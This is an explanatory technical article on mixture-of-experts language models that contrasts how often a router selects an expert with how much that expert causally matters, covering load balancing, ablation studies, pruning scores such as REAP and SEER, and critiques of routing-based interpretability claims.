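# Routing Frequency and Causal Importance in Modular AI Models

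## How a router chooses components, and two meanings of importance

Some AI models consist of many separate parts, only a few of which run on any given input. The most common design is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a language model in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small learned function, the router, picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). Other systems use a router to send each question to one of several complete language models. In both cases, it is easy to count how often the router picks each component. Whether the components it picks most often also matter most to the output depends on how training shaped the router and on what "matter" means.

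The design is attractive because it needs less computation than an ordinary "dense" model of the same size, which uses all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on every token. OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion per token. It has 16 layers with 64 experts in each, and its routers choose 8 per layer, so a token passes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts. Its developers released the weights, training data and code, and much of the research on expert importance uses it. It is small by current standards; *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that runs 16 of 896 routed experts per token.

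### Inside one layer

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it back. An MoE layer in OLMoE computes its update as follows.

1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, which yields 64 scores, one per expert.
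2. A function called softmax turns the scores into 64 probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the 8 experts with the highest probabilities (the "top k", with k = 8). The other 56 do not run.
4. Each of the 8 experts processes the same hidden state and produces an output of its own.
5. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's gate weight, which in OLMoE is simply its probability from step 2, and adds the results together.
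6. The sum goes into the running hidden state, which the next layer reads.

Leaving out some normalisation steps, and writing h for the hidden state, gᵢ for the gate weight of expert i and Eᵢ(h) for its output, the whole operation is

new h = h + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(h), summed over the selected experts.

OLMoE's eight gate weights add up to less than 1 because some of the probability goes to the unselected experts. Other models rescale the selected experts' weights to add up to exactly 1.

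An expert's routing frequency is the share of tokens for which the router selects it. If OLMoE's routers spread tokens evenly, every expert would have a frequency of 8/64, or 12.5%. Routing mass is a related measure that adds up probabilities or gate weights instead of counting selections. The two can differ, since an expert that often ranks last among the eight selected can have a high frequency but little mass. Neither measures the size of the expert's output, Eᵢ(h). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that selection gives an expert only "the opportunity to process the token" and that its output may still be close to zero.

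Some models also contain shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router and so have a frequency of 100% by construction. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) adopted them in *DeepSeekMoE* to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Their 16-billion-parameter model has 2 shared experts and 64 routed experts per MoE layer, and each token uses 6 of the routed experts. The design is common, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps it, but Muennighoff and colleagues left it out after finding that a shared expert made their model slightly worse.

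### Load balancing

Without countermeasures, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training also receives more updates, improves faster and attracts still more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, but the other experts remained "dead weights" that took up memory and did nothing.

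The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven routing that developers add to the training objective. For a layer with N experts it is

N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, summed over all experts,

where fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the routing probability that expert i receives. These are routing frequency and routing mass again. In the simplest case, with one selection per token among 64 experts, the penalty is 1 under perfectly even routing and 64 when one expert takes every token with full probability. OLMoE's developers multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the main loss.

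Routing frequency therefore depends partly on the training recipe. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of computing the penalty. Training software commonly computes it within a micro-batch, which holds only a few passages of text, often from a single subject, so the router has to spread even a page of pure mathematics across all the experts. The alternative is to compute it over the whole training batch, which mixes many subjects. Under micro-batch balancing, no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, whereas under whole-batch balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The whole-batch models also generally scored better on benchmarks, so their higher frequencies probably reflect real specialisation that the stricter penalty had suppressed. Comparing a frequency of 0.14 in one model with 0.22 in another therefore requires knowing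 how each model was balanced.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another balancing method, which adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing the top k but computes the gate weights from the original scores. After each step, training lowers an expert's bias if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.30 and 0.32 compete for the last place, and only the first has a bias, of 0.05. The first expert is selected, but its weight is still based on 0.30. An expert can therefore be selected more often because it was underused, even if it suits the tokens no better than before.

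In the first several layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula rather than a learned one assigns experts based on the token's identity. How often an expert is used in these layers therefore depends only on how common its tokens are in the text.

The rest of the training objective does not tie how often an expert is chosen to how much the model needs it, either. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the language-modelling loss scores only the route the model took, and load balancing depends only on aggregate routing statistics. Neither compares the chosen experts with those left out. A router may still learn to send tokens to the experts that help most, but confirming this requires a test other than counting selections.

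### Measuring the cost of removing an expert

The direct test of a component's causal importance is to ablate it, which means silencing it and measuring what changes. The usual measure is the model's loss, which for a single token is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats. An ablation that adds 0.001 nats lowers that probability to 49.95%, which hardly anyone would notice, while one that adds 2 nats lowers it to about 7%.

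In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ablate an expert by replacing its output with zero at one token, then record the change in loss there. In OLMoE, they removed the expert with the largest gate weight at 500 positions in Wikipedia text. Removing it in the first layer raised the loss by an average of 0.009 nats, and removing it in the last layer raised the loss by 0.082 nats, lowering the probability of the right token by roughly 1% and 8%.

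An ablation can also replace the disabled expert with another one. Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in a small DeepSeekMoE model and ran one more routed expert in its place to keep the amount of computation the same. The average loss on their test text still rose from 1.808 to 2.414, a very large increase. The most heavily used component was crucial in this case, but its developers had designed it for that role and no router had chosen it.

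### Importance per use and total importance

"How much does this expert matter?" can mean two different things. Importance per use is the average cost of removing the expert on the occasions when the router selects it. Total importance is the cost of removing it averaged over a whole body of text, including all the tokens that never reach it. To a first approximation,

total importance = routing frequency × importance per use.

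Two invented experts show how far apart the answers can be.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Routing frequency | 40% | 0.1% |
| Importance per use | 0.001 nats | 2 nats |
| Total importance, per token of text | 0.0004 nats | 0.002 nats |

Over a million tokens, A runs 400,000 times, and removing it increases the total loss by 400 nats. B runs 1,000 times, and removing it increases the total loss by 2,000 nats. B therefore has five times A's total importance and 2,000 times its importance per use, although the router picks A 400 times as often.

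The formula is approximate because an expert's output at one token can affect later tokens through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. Removing an expert everywhere may therefore raise the loss at tokens the router never sent to it.

Frequency is one of the two factors in total importance, so the two are to some extent related by definition. Frequency would rank experts well by total importance if they all had similar importance per use. It ranks them poorly when importance per use varies more than frequency does. Load balancing makes this more likely because it evens out the frequencies but not necessarily the importance per use.

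Total importance also depends heavily on the choice of text. If B handles some specialised notation, and the router sends it 5% of tokens in a technical corpus instead of 0.1%, its total importance rises to 0.1 nats per token even though the expert has not changed. Someone who wants to shrink a model for everyday use may reasonably care about total importance on everyday text. Importance per use is more informative for someone who is trying to understand what B does or is worried about losing a rare ability.

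Research on pruning, in which engineers permanently delete experts to save memory, formalizes the same distinction. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write many existing scores as one formula with two settings. The first adds up an expert's contributions over all the tokens it receives, so frequently used experts score higher. The second divides that sum by the number of those tokens to give an average per use. These scores estimate importance from gate weights and output sizes, without ablating the expert. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about the error a pruned model makes in reproducing the original model's outputs. When that error is simply summed over tokens, each expert's tokens influence the total in proportion to how often the expert is used. Weighting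 each token by the inverse frequencies of its experts removes this effect, so every expert counts equally.

### Observation and intervention

The distinction matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because routing records are easy to collect and easy to read as descriptions of function. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), for instance, identifies "language-related experts" as those with the highest routing frequency on text in each language. These frequencies accurately describe where the router sends French or Chinese tokens, but they do not yet establish that the model's French would get worse without those experts.

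Engmann and colleagues frame the problem in terms of the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung covers associations, such as "the router often selects this expert on French text". The second covers the effects of interventions, such as "silencing this expert makes the model worse at French". Evidence of an association does not by itself support a claim about the effect of an intervention. A frequently selected expert may contribute almost nothing to the sum, or the remaining experts may make up for its absence. Engmann and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2019 about attention weights, which record how strongly a model draws on each word of its input. Jain and Wallace found that these weights did not predict the effect of perturbing the corresponding inputs, although many people had read them as explanations of a model's predictions.

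A frequency of zero is the exception, because an expert that the router never selects on some body of text adds nothing there, and silencing it cannot change the output. Muennighoff and colleagues infer that an expert that receives no tokens from a subject can be removed without any loss of performance on that subject. The inference does not extend to experts that the router selects rarely. The router selects Expert B for only one token in a thousand, but silencing it raises the loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens.

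## What removing one expert does to a layer's output

An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum, so the immediate effect of deleting one expert follows from a few lines of algebra. Liu and colleagues derive their family of pruning scores from this calculation. The effect depends on how often the router selects the expert, how much weight it gives the expert's output, and how large that output is, but a selection count measures only the first of these.

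### The lost contribution and the rerouting remainder

The layer's output at one token is Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ, summed over the selected experts, where Eᵢ is short for Eᵢ(h). If we delete expert j and the row of the router's matrix that scores it, three things happen at each token that the router used to send to j.

1. The contribution gⱼ · Eⱼ drops out of the sum.
2. The router promotes a replacement, r, the best-scoring expert that had missed the cut.
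3. The gate weights of the other selected experts change, because all the weights must still add up to 1.

Subtracting the new output from the old one gives the change,

Δ = gⱼ · Eⱼ + ρ.

The term ρ is the rerouting remainder, which collects the effects of steps 2 and 3:

ρ = Σ (gᵢ − g′ᵢ) · Eᵢ − g′ᵣ · Eᵣ, summed over the experts that stay selected.

The primes mark gate weights after the deletion. (In OLMoE, whose gate weights do not add up to 1, deleting one expert's row instead raises the other 63 probabilities a little at every token, including tokens that would not have used the deleted expert.)

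The replacement expert and the new weights can offset the loss of the deleted expert's contribution or add to it. Suppose a layer selects two experts per token and, for simplicity, each expert outputs a single number. Expert i has weight 0.6 and output 1, and expert j has weight 0.4 and output 2, so the layer's output is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. After j is deleted, its replacement r gets weight 0.25 and i's weight rises to 0.75. If r's output is also 2, the layer's output becomes 1.25, a change of only 0.15 even though j had contributed 0.8. If r's output is −2, the layer's output becomes 0.25, a change of 1.15, which is well over j's lost contribution.

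Deleting an expert therefore differs from silencing it. Engmann and colleagues' ablations silence an expert without changing the routing, so the layer's output loses exactly gⱼ · Eⱼ.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, group the same terms differently, into a substitution error and a renormalization error. The substitution error is the lost contribution minus the replacement's contribution, and the renormalization error comes from reweighting the surviving experts. They treat the substitution error as dominant because reweighting multiplies the survivors' outputs by a common factor without changing their direction.

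Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) prove in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that replacements never receive more total gate weight than the deleted experts had, because the deleted experts had outscored them. In the example, r receives a weight of 0.25 where j had 0.4. Tseng and colleagues also argue that the renormalization error is small whenever the two totals are close, which they expect in practice because pruning usually removes experts that ranked low among those selected. This is less likely to hold for an expert that tends to rank first. If j had a weight of 0.5 and r receives 0.2, the survivors' combined weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

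### Exact damage and a cheaper proxy

To rank experts, Liu and colleagues reduce each change to its size, written ‖Δ‖, which is the length of the vector. Adding up the sizes over a sample of text gives an exact damage score:

exact damage = Σ ‖Δ‖, summed over the tokens that the router sends to expert j.

Measuring the effect of removing each expert in turn takes a lot of compute, because it requires masking the expert's router score, redoing the selection and recomputing the gate weights at every token the expert received. Zhang (2026) points out in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* that the router scores already stored for a token determine exactly which experts it would use after a deletion, as long as its hidden state stays the same. Getting the replacement expert's output is harder than working out the new routing, because the replacement did not run on that token the first time.

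The cheaper score drops the remainder and keeps only the lost contribution:

proxy damage = Σ gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖, summed over the same tokens.

A single ordinary pass through the text gives this number for every expert. Its error is at most the sum of the sizes of the remainders, but nothing in the algebra suggests that this sum is small. In the two-expert example, when r's output is 2, the remainder is −0.65, nearly as large in magnitude as the lost contribution of 0.8.

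The case for the proxy is therefore empirical. Liu and colleagues computed both scores on about half a million tokens of web text in four models (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ERNIE-4.5-21B and Qwen3-30B) and compared the experts that would be pruned from each layer under each score. At pruning ratios of 25% and 50%, the overlap was mostly close to or above 0.95. The lowest value was a little above 0.85, for Qwen3 at 25%. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, so pruning 25% gives a list of 32 for each score. If the overlap is the fraction of a list that is shared, about 27 experts appear on both lists, compared with about 8 for two random lists.

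This is good evidence that the proxy is adequate for choosing which experts to prune, but weaker evidence that the remainder is unimportant. The comparison covers only which experts are on the lists, not how much damage removing them does. Both scores are also sums over the same tokens, so an expert that receives very few tokens will score low on both, whatever its replacement does.

### One formula for many scores

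The proxy multiplies three factors at each token: whether the router selected the expert, its gate weight and the size of its output. Liu and colleagues turn each factor into a setting:

S(b, α, β) = (1/Nᵇ) · Σ gᵅ · ‖E‖ᵝ, summed over the N tokens that the router sends to the expert.

The score is a total when b = 0 and an average per use when b = 1. Setting α to 0 removes the gate weights from the score, and setting β to 0 removes the output sizes. Several scores that researchers proposed separately belong to this family.

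| Score | (b, α, β) | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | Number of selections |
| SEER | (0, 1, 0) | Total gate weight |
| EAN (Expert Activation Norm) | (0, 0, 1) | Total output size |
| Proxy damage | (0, 1, 1) | Total of gate weight × output size |
| REAP (Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning) | (1, 1, 1) | Average of gate weight × output size, per selection |
| MAN (Mean Activation Norm) | (1, 0, 1) | Average output size, per selection |

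The combination (1, 0, 0) divides the number of selections by itself, so every expert scores 1. An average per use can distinguish between experts only if it includes the gate weight or the output.

The two scores that use routing alone come from Muzio, Sun and He (2024), in *SEER-MoE*. They justify counting selections as a way to estimate the probability that the router will activate an expert on similar text, so the count measures use rather than effect. Because a count treats narrow and confident selections alike, they also propose a "soft" count that adds up router probabilities. Their version sums over all tokens, while the version of Liu and colleagues sums only over tokens where the router selects the expert. An expert that consistently ranks just outside the top k would therefore get a sizeable score under the original definition and zero under the later one.

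Weighting each selection by its gate weight may change little on its own. *MoE-Sieve* (2026), which describes a method for fine-tuning only some of a model's experts, compares the top quarter of experts in each layer by selection count with the top quarter by total gate weight. It measures their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The index was 0.981 for OLMoE, 0.920 for a Qwen model and 0.646 for a DeepSeek model. The two lists are nearly identical in OLMoE, so if selection counts are misleading there, switching to total gate weight will not fix the problem.

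The remaining scores also use the size of the output. EAN comes from a 2025 comparison of pruning criteria by Jaiswal and colleagues. Liu and colleagues introduced MAN and also tried squaring the output size (β = 2), which gives more credit to occasional large outputs. For example, if one expert's output always has size 1 and another's has size 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, both have an average size of 1, but their average squared sizes are 1 and 10.

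The totals and the averages are closely related:

proxy damage = number of selections × REAP,

EAN = number of selections × MAN.

These equations have the same form as the earlier approximation, in which total importance equals routing frequency times importance per use. They hold exactly, but they describe the size of an expert's output, not the model's loss.

The number of selections is also the factor that varies most with the text. Liu and colleagues scored the same experts on web text, code and mathematics, then compared the lists of lowest-ranked experts. The lists agreed substantially more when the scores were averages per use instead of totals. Removing the gate weights raised the agreement further, which suggests that gate weights also partly reflect the subject of the sample.

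Size is still a crude summary of an output. An expert that adds almost the same large vector every time would score highly on MAN, even though a fixed vector could replace it. A method called MoNE is designed to catch such cases by measuring how much an expert's output varies from token to token, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not account for this variation.

### The error bound behind REAP

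Lasby and colleagues justify REAP with a limit on the substitution error. The replacement's weight is at most gⱼ, and the size of a difference between two vectors is at most the sum of their sizes, so

‖gⱼ · Eⱼ − g′ᵣ · Eᵣ‖ ≤ gⱼ · (‖Eⱼ‖ + ‖Eᵣ‖).

In the two-expert example, the right-hand side is 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6. The actual substitution error was 0.3 when the replacement's output was 2 and 1.3 when it was −2.

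Ordinary calibration records gⱼ and ‖Eⱼ‖ but not ‖Eᵣ‖, because the replacement expert did not run and differs from token to token. REAP therefore scores experts by gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖ alone. Removing experts with low scores keeps the known part of the bound small, and a small gⱼ also reduces the unknown part. Lasby and colleagues rightly call this a heuristic. An expert can score low because its own output is tiny, and a replacement with a large output could then still cause a considerable error. The bound also leaves out the renormalization error.

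Tseng and colleagues prove a looser bound that does not require knowing the replacement. For a single deleted expert, the substitution error is at most (1 + R) · gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖, where R is the largest output size in the layer divided by the smallest. If R is 10, the bound is 11 times the size of the lost contribution. They describe this as a worst case, far from what happens in practice.

Their derivation also shows what any score based on sizes leaves out. Write u for the deleted expert's weighted output and v for its replacement's. The squared substitution error is

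‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v.

The last term lowers the error when the two outputs point in similar directions. No member of the S(b, α, β) family includes this term, so an expert whose replacement would be a near-duplicate can score as high as one that no other expert could replace.

REAP is also distinctive in averaging only over tokens where the expert is active. Lasby and colleagues define the pruning error over those tokens alone to protect specialists that the router seldom selects but that contribute a great deal when selected. An average over all tokens would equal the proxy damage divided by a constant, and rare experts would tend to score low. The inequality applies to one token at a time, so it does not determine which average is right.

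### A worked example

In a new hypothetical example, a router processes a sample of 1,000 tokens. It picks expert A for 400 tokens, each time with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of size 1. It picks expert B for 10 tokens, each time with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of size 10.

| Score | Expert A | Expert B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 400 | 10 | A |
| SEER | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | A |
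| EAN | 400 × 1 = 400 | 10 × 10 = 100 | A |
| Proxy damage | 400 × 0.1 × 1 = 40 | 10 × 0.5 × 10 = 50 | B |
| REAP | 40 / 400 = 0.1 | 50 / 10 = 5 | B |
| MAN | 400 / 400 = 1 | 100 / 10 = 10 | B |

An engineer who had to delete one of the two experts would choose B based on Frequency, SEER or EAN, and A based on any of the other three scores.

The router selects A 40 times as often as B, but B has 5 times the gate weight and 10 times the output size. Gate weight alone would reduce A's lead in total damage from 40:1 to 8:1, and output size alone would reduce it to 4:1. Together they give B a factor of 50, which exceeds A's 40 and puts B ahead. REAP and MAN are averages per use, so A's 400 selections don't raise its score, and B leads by 50:1 on REAP and 10:1 on MAN.

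B's lead in total damage depends on a few selections. With 8 selections instead of 10, B would tie with A at 40, and with 7 it would fall behind. A slightly different sample of text could easily change the count that much, but it would leave REAP and MAN unchanged.

Ranking the experts by exact damage could also give a different order. If A's replacement produces nearly the same output with nearly the same weight, deleting A changes almost nothing. If the replacement's output has size 10, the substitution error could reach 0.1 × (1 + 10) = 1.1 at each token, or 440 in total. By the same reasoning, B's total substitution error could be anywhere between about 0 and 100.

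Routing mass limits the damage if the experts' outputs are bounded. Deleting expert j removes its weight gⱼ and shifts the same amount of weight to the replacement and the remaining experts. If no expert's output in the layer is larger than M, the layer's output changes by at most 2 · M · gⱼ at that token. Over the whole sample, the exact damage is at most 2 · M times the expert's SEER score. *SPARE* (2026), which presents a method for deciding how many experts to prune from each layer, proves a bound of this kind for any set of deleted experts.

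With M = 10, the ceiling is 800 for A and 100 for B. Because of this ceiling, an expert with very little routing mass cannot change the layer's output much in total. But the ceiling is unreliable for ranking experts, since it is far higher for A even though B has the larger proxy damage. It also doesn't rule out a severe change at each of the few tokens that use B.

### From one layer to the final answer

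These quantities measure how much one layer's output changes, whereas causal importance concerns the model's output. Changes of equal size in a layer's output can have very different effects on the model's output, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions in the hidden state than to others.

Zhang proves that measurements from within a layer cannot, in general, show which of two deletions will have the larger effect on the model's final output. His construction has two versions of the later layers, one sensitive to the error from the first deletion and the other to the error from the second. All measurements inside the layer are identical in both versions, so any score based on them ranks the deletions the same way both times and must be wrong for one version. The more unevenly the later layers respond to different errors, the more the deletions' final effects can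 differ. If later layers can multiply a squared error by anything from 0.5 to 5, two deletions with equal squared errors in the layer could differ tenfold in their final effect.

Zhang also reports a case from pruning individual weights in a dense model. A score based on the local curvature of the loss had a reliability of 0.906 between two halves of the data. It predicted improvements of about 16% over two control methods, but the models selected with it were 6.0% and 7.7% worse than the controls. Experts may behave differently from individual weights, but the result shows that a repeatable score is not necessarily valid. In an MoE model, deleting an expert also changes the hidden states that later routers receive, so those routers may select different experts.

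Selection counts can be compared between layers, but output sizes have no common scale. Every layer of OLMoE makes eight selections per token, so a count of 400 is the same share of the routing in layer 2 as in layer 15. Muzio and colleagues rely on this when they rank the experts of all layers in one list. A change of size 5 in a layer's output, however, probably matters less where the hidden state is large. Liu and colleagues rank experts only within a layer and prune the same share from each layer.

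Like total importance, total damage, whether exact or approximate, includes frequency as a factor, so part of any correlation between frequency and total damage is built in. Testing whether the router more often selects experts that contribute more per use requires a per-use measure, such as REAP, MAN or the change in loss when an expert is silenced at a single token.

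## What routing records show about heavily used experts

Routing records often show that the same few experts are among the most used, whatever the text is about. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call these experts a "Standing Committee" and regard them as the backbone of the model's computation.

### How the audit finds a committee

Wang and colleagues audited each layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 routed experts per layer, 6 selected per token, plus 2 shared experts) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts, 8 selected). They ran each model on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and the humanities.

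1. Record the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token of each question.
2. Average them within each domain to get every expert's routing mass there.
3. Rank the experts in each domain. All experts outside the top k share rank k + 1.
4. Keep the experts that reach the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
5. Of these, the committee consists of the experts that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank across domains.

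The averages in step 2 are called the "Expert Contribution Index", but they contain only router probabilities.

| Model | MoE layers | Committee size | Committee's share of routing mass | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

The committee therefore holds most of the routing mass in only 15 of 90 layers, although Wang and colleagues describe such a majority as the consistent pattern. The agreement between domains is more impressive, since pairs of domains in OLMoE share an average of between seven and eight of their top eight experts.

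The committees' shares mostly reflect the fact that the router nearly always selects their members at the last token of an MMLU question. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router always selected the same four experts and gave all six selected experts equal weight, each of the four would hold a sixth of the mass, and together they would hold 67%. The model's three four-member committees hold 66%, 66% and 71%.

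That token may be a poor place to compare domains, because multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If these prompts did, some of the agreement between domains comes from the format. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the top six experts were the same in all nine domains.

Wang and colleagues addressed this concern by repeating the audit on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the routing mass, so the concentration is not peculiar to MMLU. But most of the members were different. Their results for 14 layers list 28 committee places, and 8 belong to experts that were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance alone would give about one. The router seems to favour a few experts on very different texts, but the committee is much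 less stable across kinds of text than across MMLU subjects.

Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model runs per token. When Wang and colleagues reduced this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained. When they reduced it to 4, 17% remained.

### What rests on observation, and what on removal

Wang and colleagues conclude that committee members handle reasoning and syntax, while the other experts supply specialist knowledge. Their evidence is a chart of which words activate which committee members in OLMoE and Qwen3. "Which", "Suppose" and question marks go to one set of members, and "the", "a" and "in" go to an overlapping set. Chemical symbols and financial jargon are spread over many experts. They therefore infer the roles in reasoning and syntax from routing alone. They also suggest that load balancing works against a model's natural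 organisation, but they did not train any models, so this suggestion is also based on routing patterns.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Wang and colleagues called the study "observational and inference-only" and removed no experts. A revised version adds a masking test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suppressed the committee in one layer at a time, rescaled the remaining routing weights and reran MMLU. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to between 33% and 38%.

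These effects are large, but it is unclear how much of them is specific to the committee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committee with random experts or with non-members that are used equally often. Such comparisons matter because switching off random experts can also have a noticeable effect, as it did in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026). Only the additional effect of switching off the same number of chosen experts counted there as evidence about them. With the committee in layer 26 masked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, whereas guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Lost knowledge alone would not explain this, so the mask may have disrupted the model's output more generally.

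The damage does not rise with the committee's share of the routing, either. The table shows the masking results for two groups of neighbouring layers alongside the audit's figures for the same layers.

| Masked layer | Committee members | Share of routing mass | Correct answers after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 56.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% |
| 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 10% |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 7% |
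| 20 | 2 | 34.3% | 6% |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 5% |

In both groups, masking the committee with the smallest share lowered scores the most. The differences are small, and the scores are so low that they barely support a ranking. Still, the test provides no evidence that experts with more routing mass matter more. It also cannot confirm the roles in reasoning and syntax, because the word chart covers OLMoE and Qwen3, while the masking covers only DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

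### What selection reveals about an expert

Herbst and colleagues studied what each expert writes into the hidden state. They collected the passages where the expert's output, multiplied by its gate weight, was largest. A language model then wrote a one-line label for each expert, and another tested the label on unseen passages. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than specializing in broad subjects or processing particular words. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

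Another of their examples shows that a word chart can mislead. One late-layer OLMoE expert promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "dungeon", "spell" and "DR" (damage reduction), even though the router sends it mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", which suggest a role in syntax. Herbst and colleagues score how unusual an expert's words are for its layer, from 0 (typical) to 1 (entirely different). At their finest level of detail, this expert scores 0.10 for the words it receives and 0.42 for the words it promotes. The committee experts that receive "the" and "in" could likewise be doing something other than syntax.

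To check their labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts in which an expert should activate at one word and promote another. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should activate at the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 prompts each and measured how much each expert's output directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labelled expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left that expert unselected 80% of the time.

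Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they did not remove any experts. They measured how much each expert directly promotes a word, which leaves out effects that pass through later layers and any compensation by other experts. Because OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The researchers recommend ablations as a further check on such labels.

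In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router select an expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predict its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster, while random features would fall into about 17. The averages were 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

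Descriptions built from these features also predicted selection better than labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the descriptions scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, while the labels scored 0.31 and 0.38. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test was easier because half of the examples were positive. Answering "active" every time would have scored 0.67 in their test and 0.26 in the newer one. They also studied the passages with the largest outputs, which may well reveal one narrow task, while the newer study covered the full set of selections, which includes many others.

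A high routing frequency can therefore come from many unrelated jobs, and the expert may matter a great deal for one of them and hardly at all for the rest. Lasy and colleagues explain when the router selects an expert, but not what the expert's output does.

### How geometry can favour an expert

A router may also select an expert constantly because of how the hidden states are arranged. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. Tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts. They confirmed both patterns in five models.

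Their account suggests how an expert could win almost every time. Suppose the hidden state of token i is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξᵢ is specific to this one. If rₑ is expert e's row of the router's matrix, then

score of expert e = rₑ·μ + rₑ·ξᵢ.

The first term is the same for every token. If it is 3 for one expert and 0 for the others, and the second term always stays between −1 and 1, that expert gets the highest score on every token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing pushes the router to make the first term equal for all experts. In practice this happens only partly, because balancing is just one part of the training objective. Wang and colleagues suggest that standing committees reflect information shared between hidden states, such as common syntax, but they did not test this on the committees.

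Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing on the answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model read them, but the patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. The researchers then kept only the 12 experts, out of 32 in each of the last two layers, that were used most on a single paragraph of text. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially once the text included the model's responses. The 20 experts deleted from each layer had looked dispensable only because the model was not yet writing. The committee audit also measures routing before the answer begins, so some of the experts it treats as peripheral could matter later.

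### From "always chosen" to "essential"

A router may select an expert on nearly every token for at least three reasons. The expert may do common work that other experts could do just as well. The router's scores may favor it from the start, even though it contributes little. Or the model's performance may depend on it. The routing record can look the same in all three cases, but two interventions should have different results.

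| Explanation | Silence the expert without replacing it | Block the expert and let the router choose a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Common work that others could do | Loss rises | Loss barely changes |
| Head start, little contribution | Loss barely changes | Loss barely changes |
| Needed | Loss rises | Loss rises |

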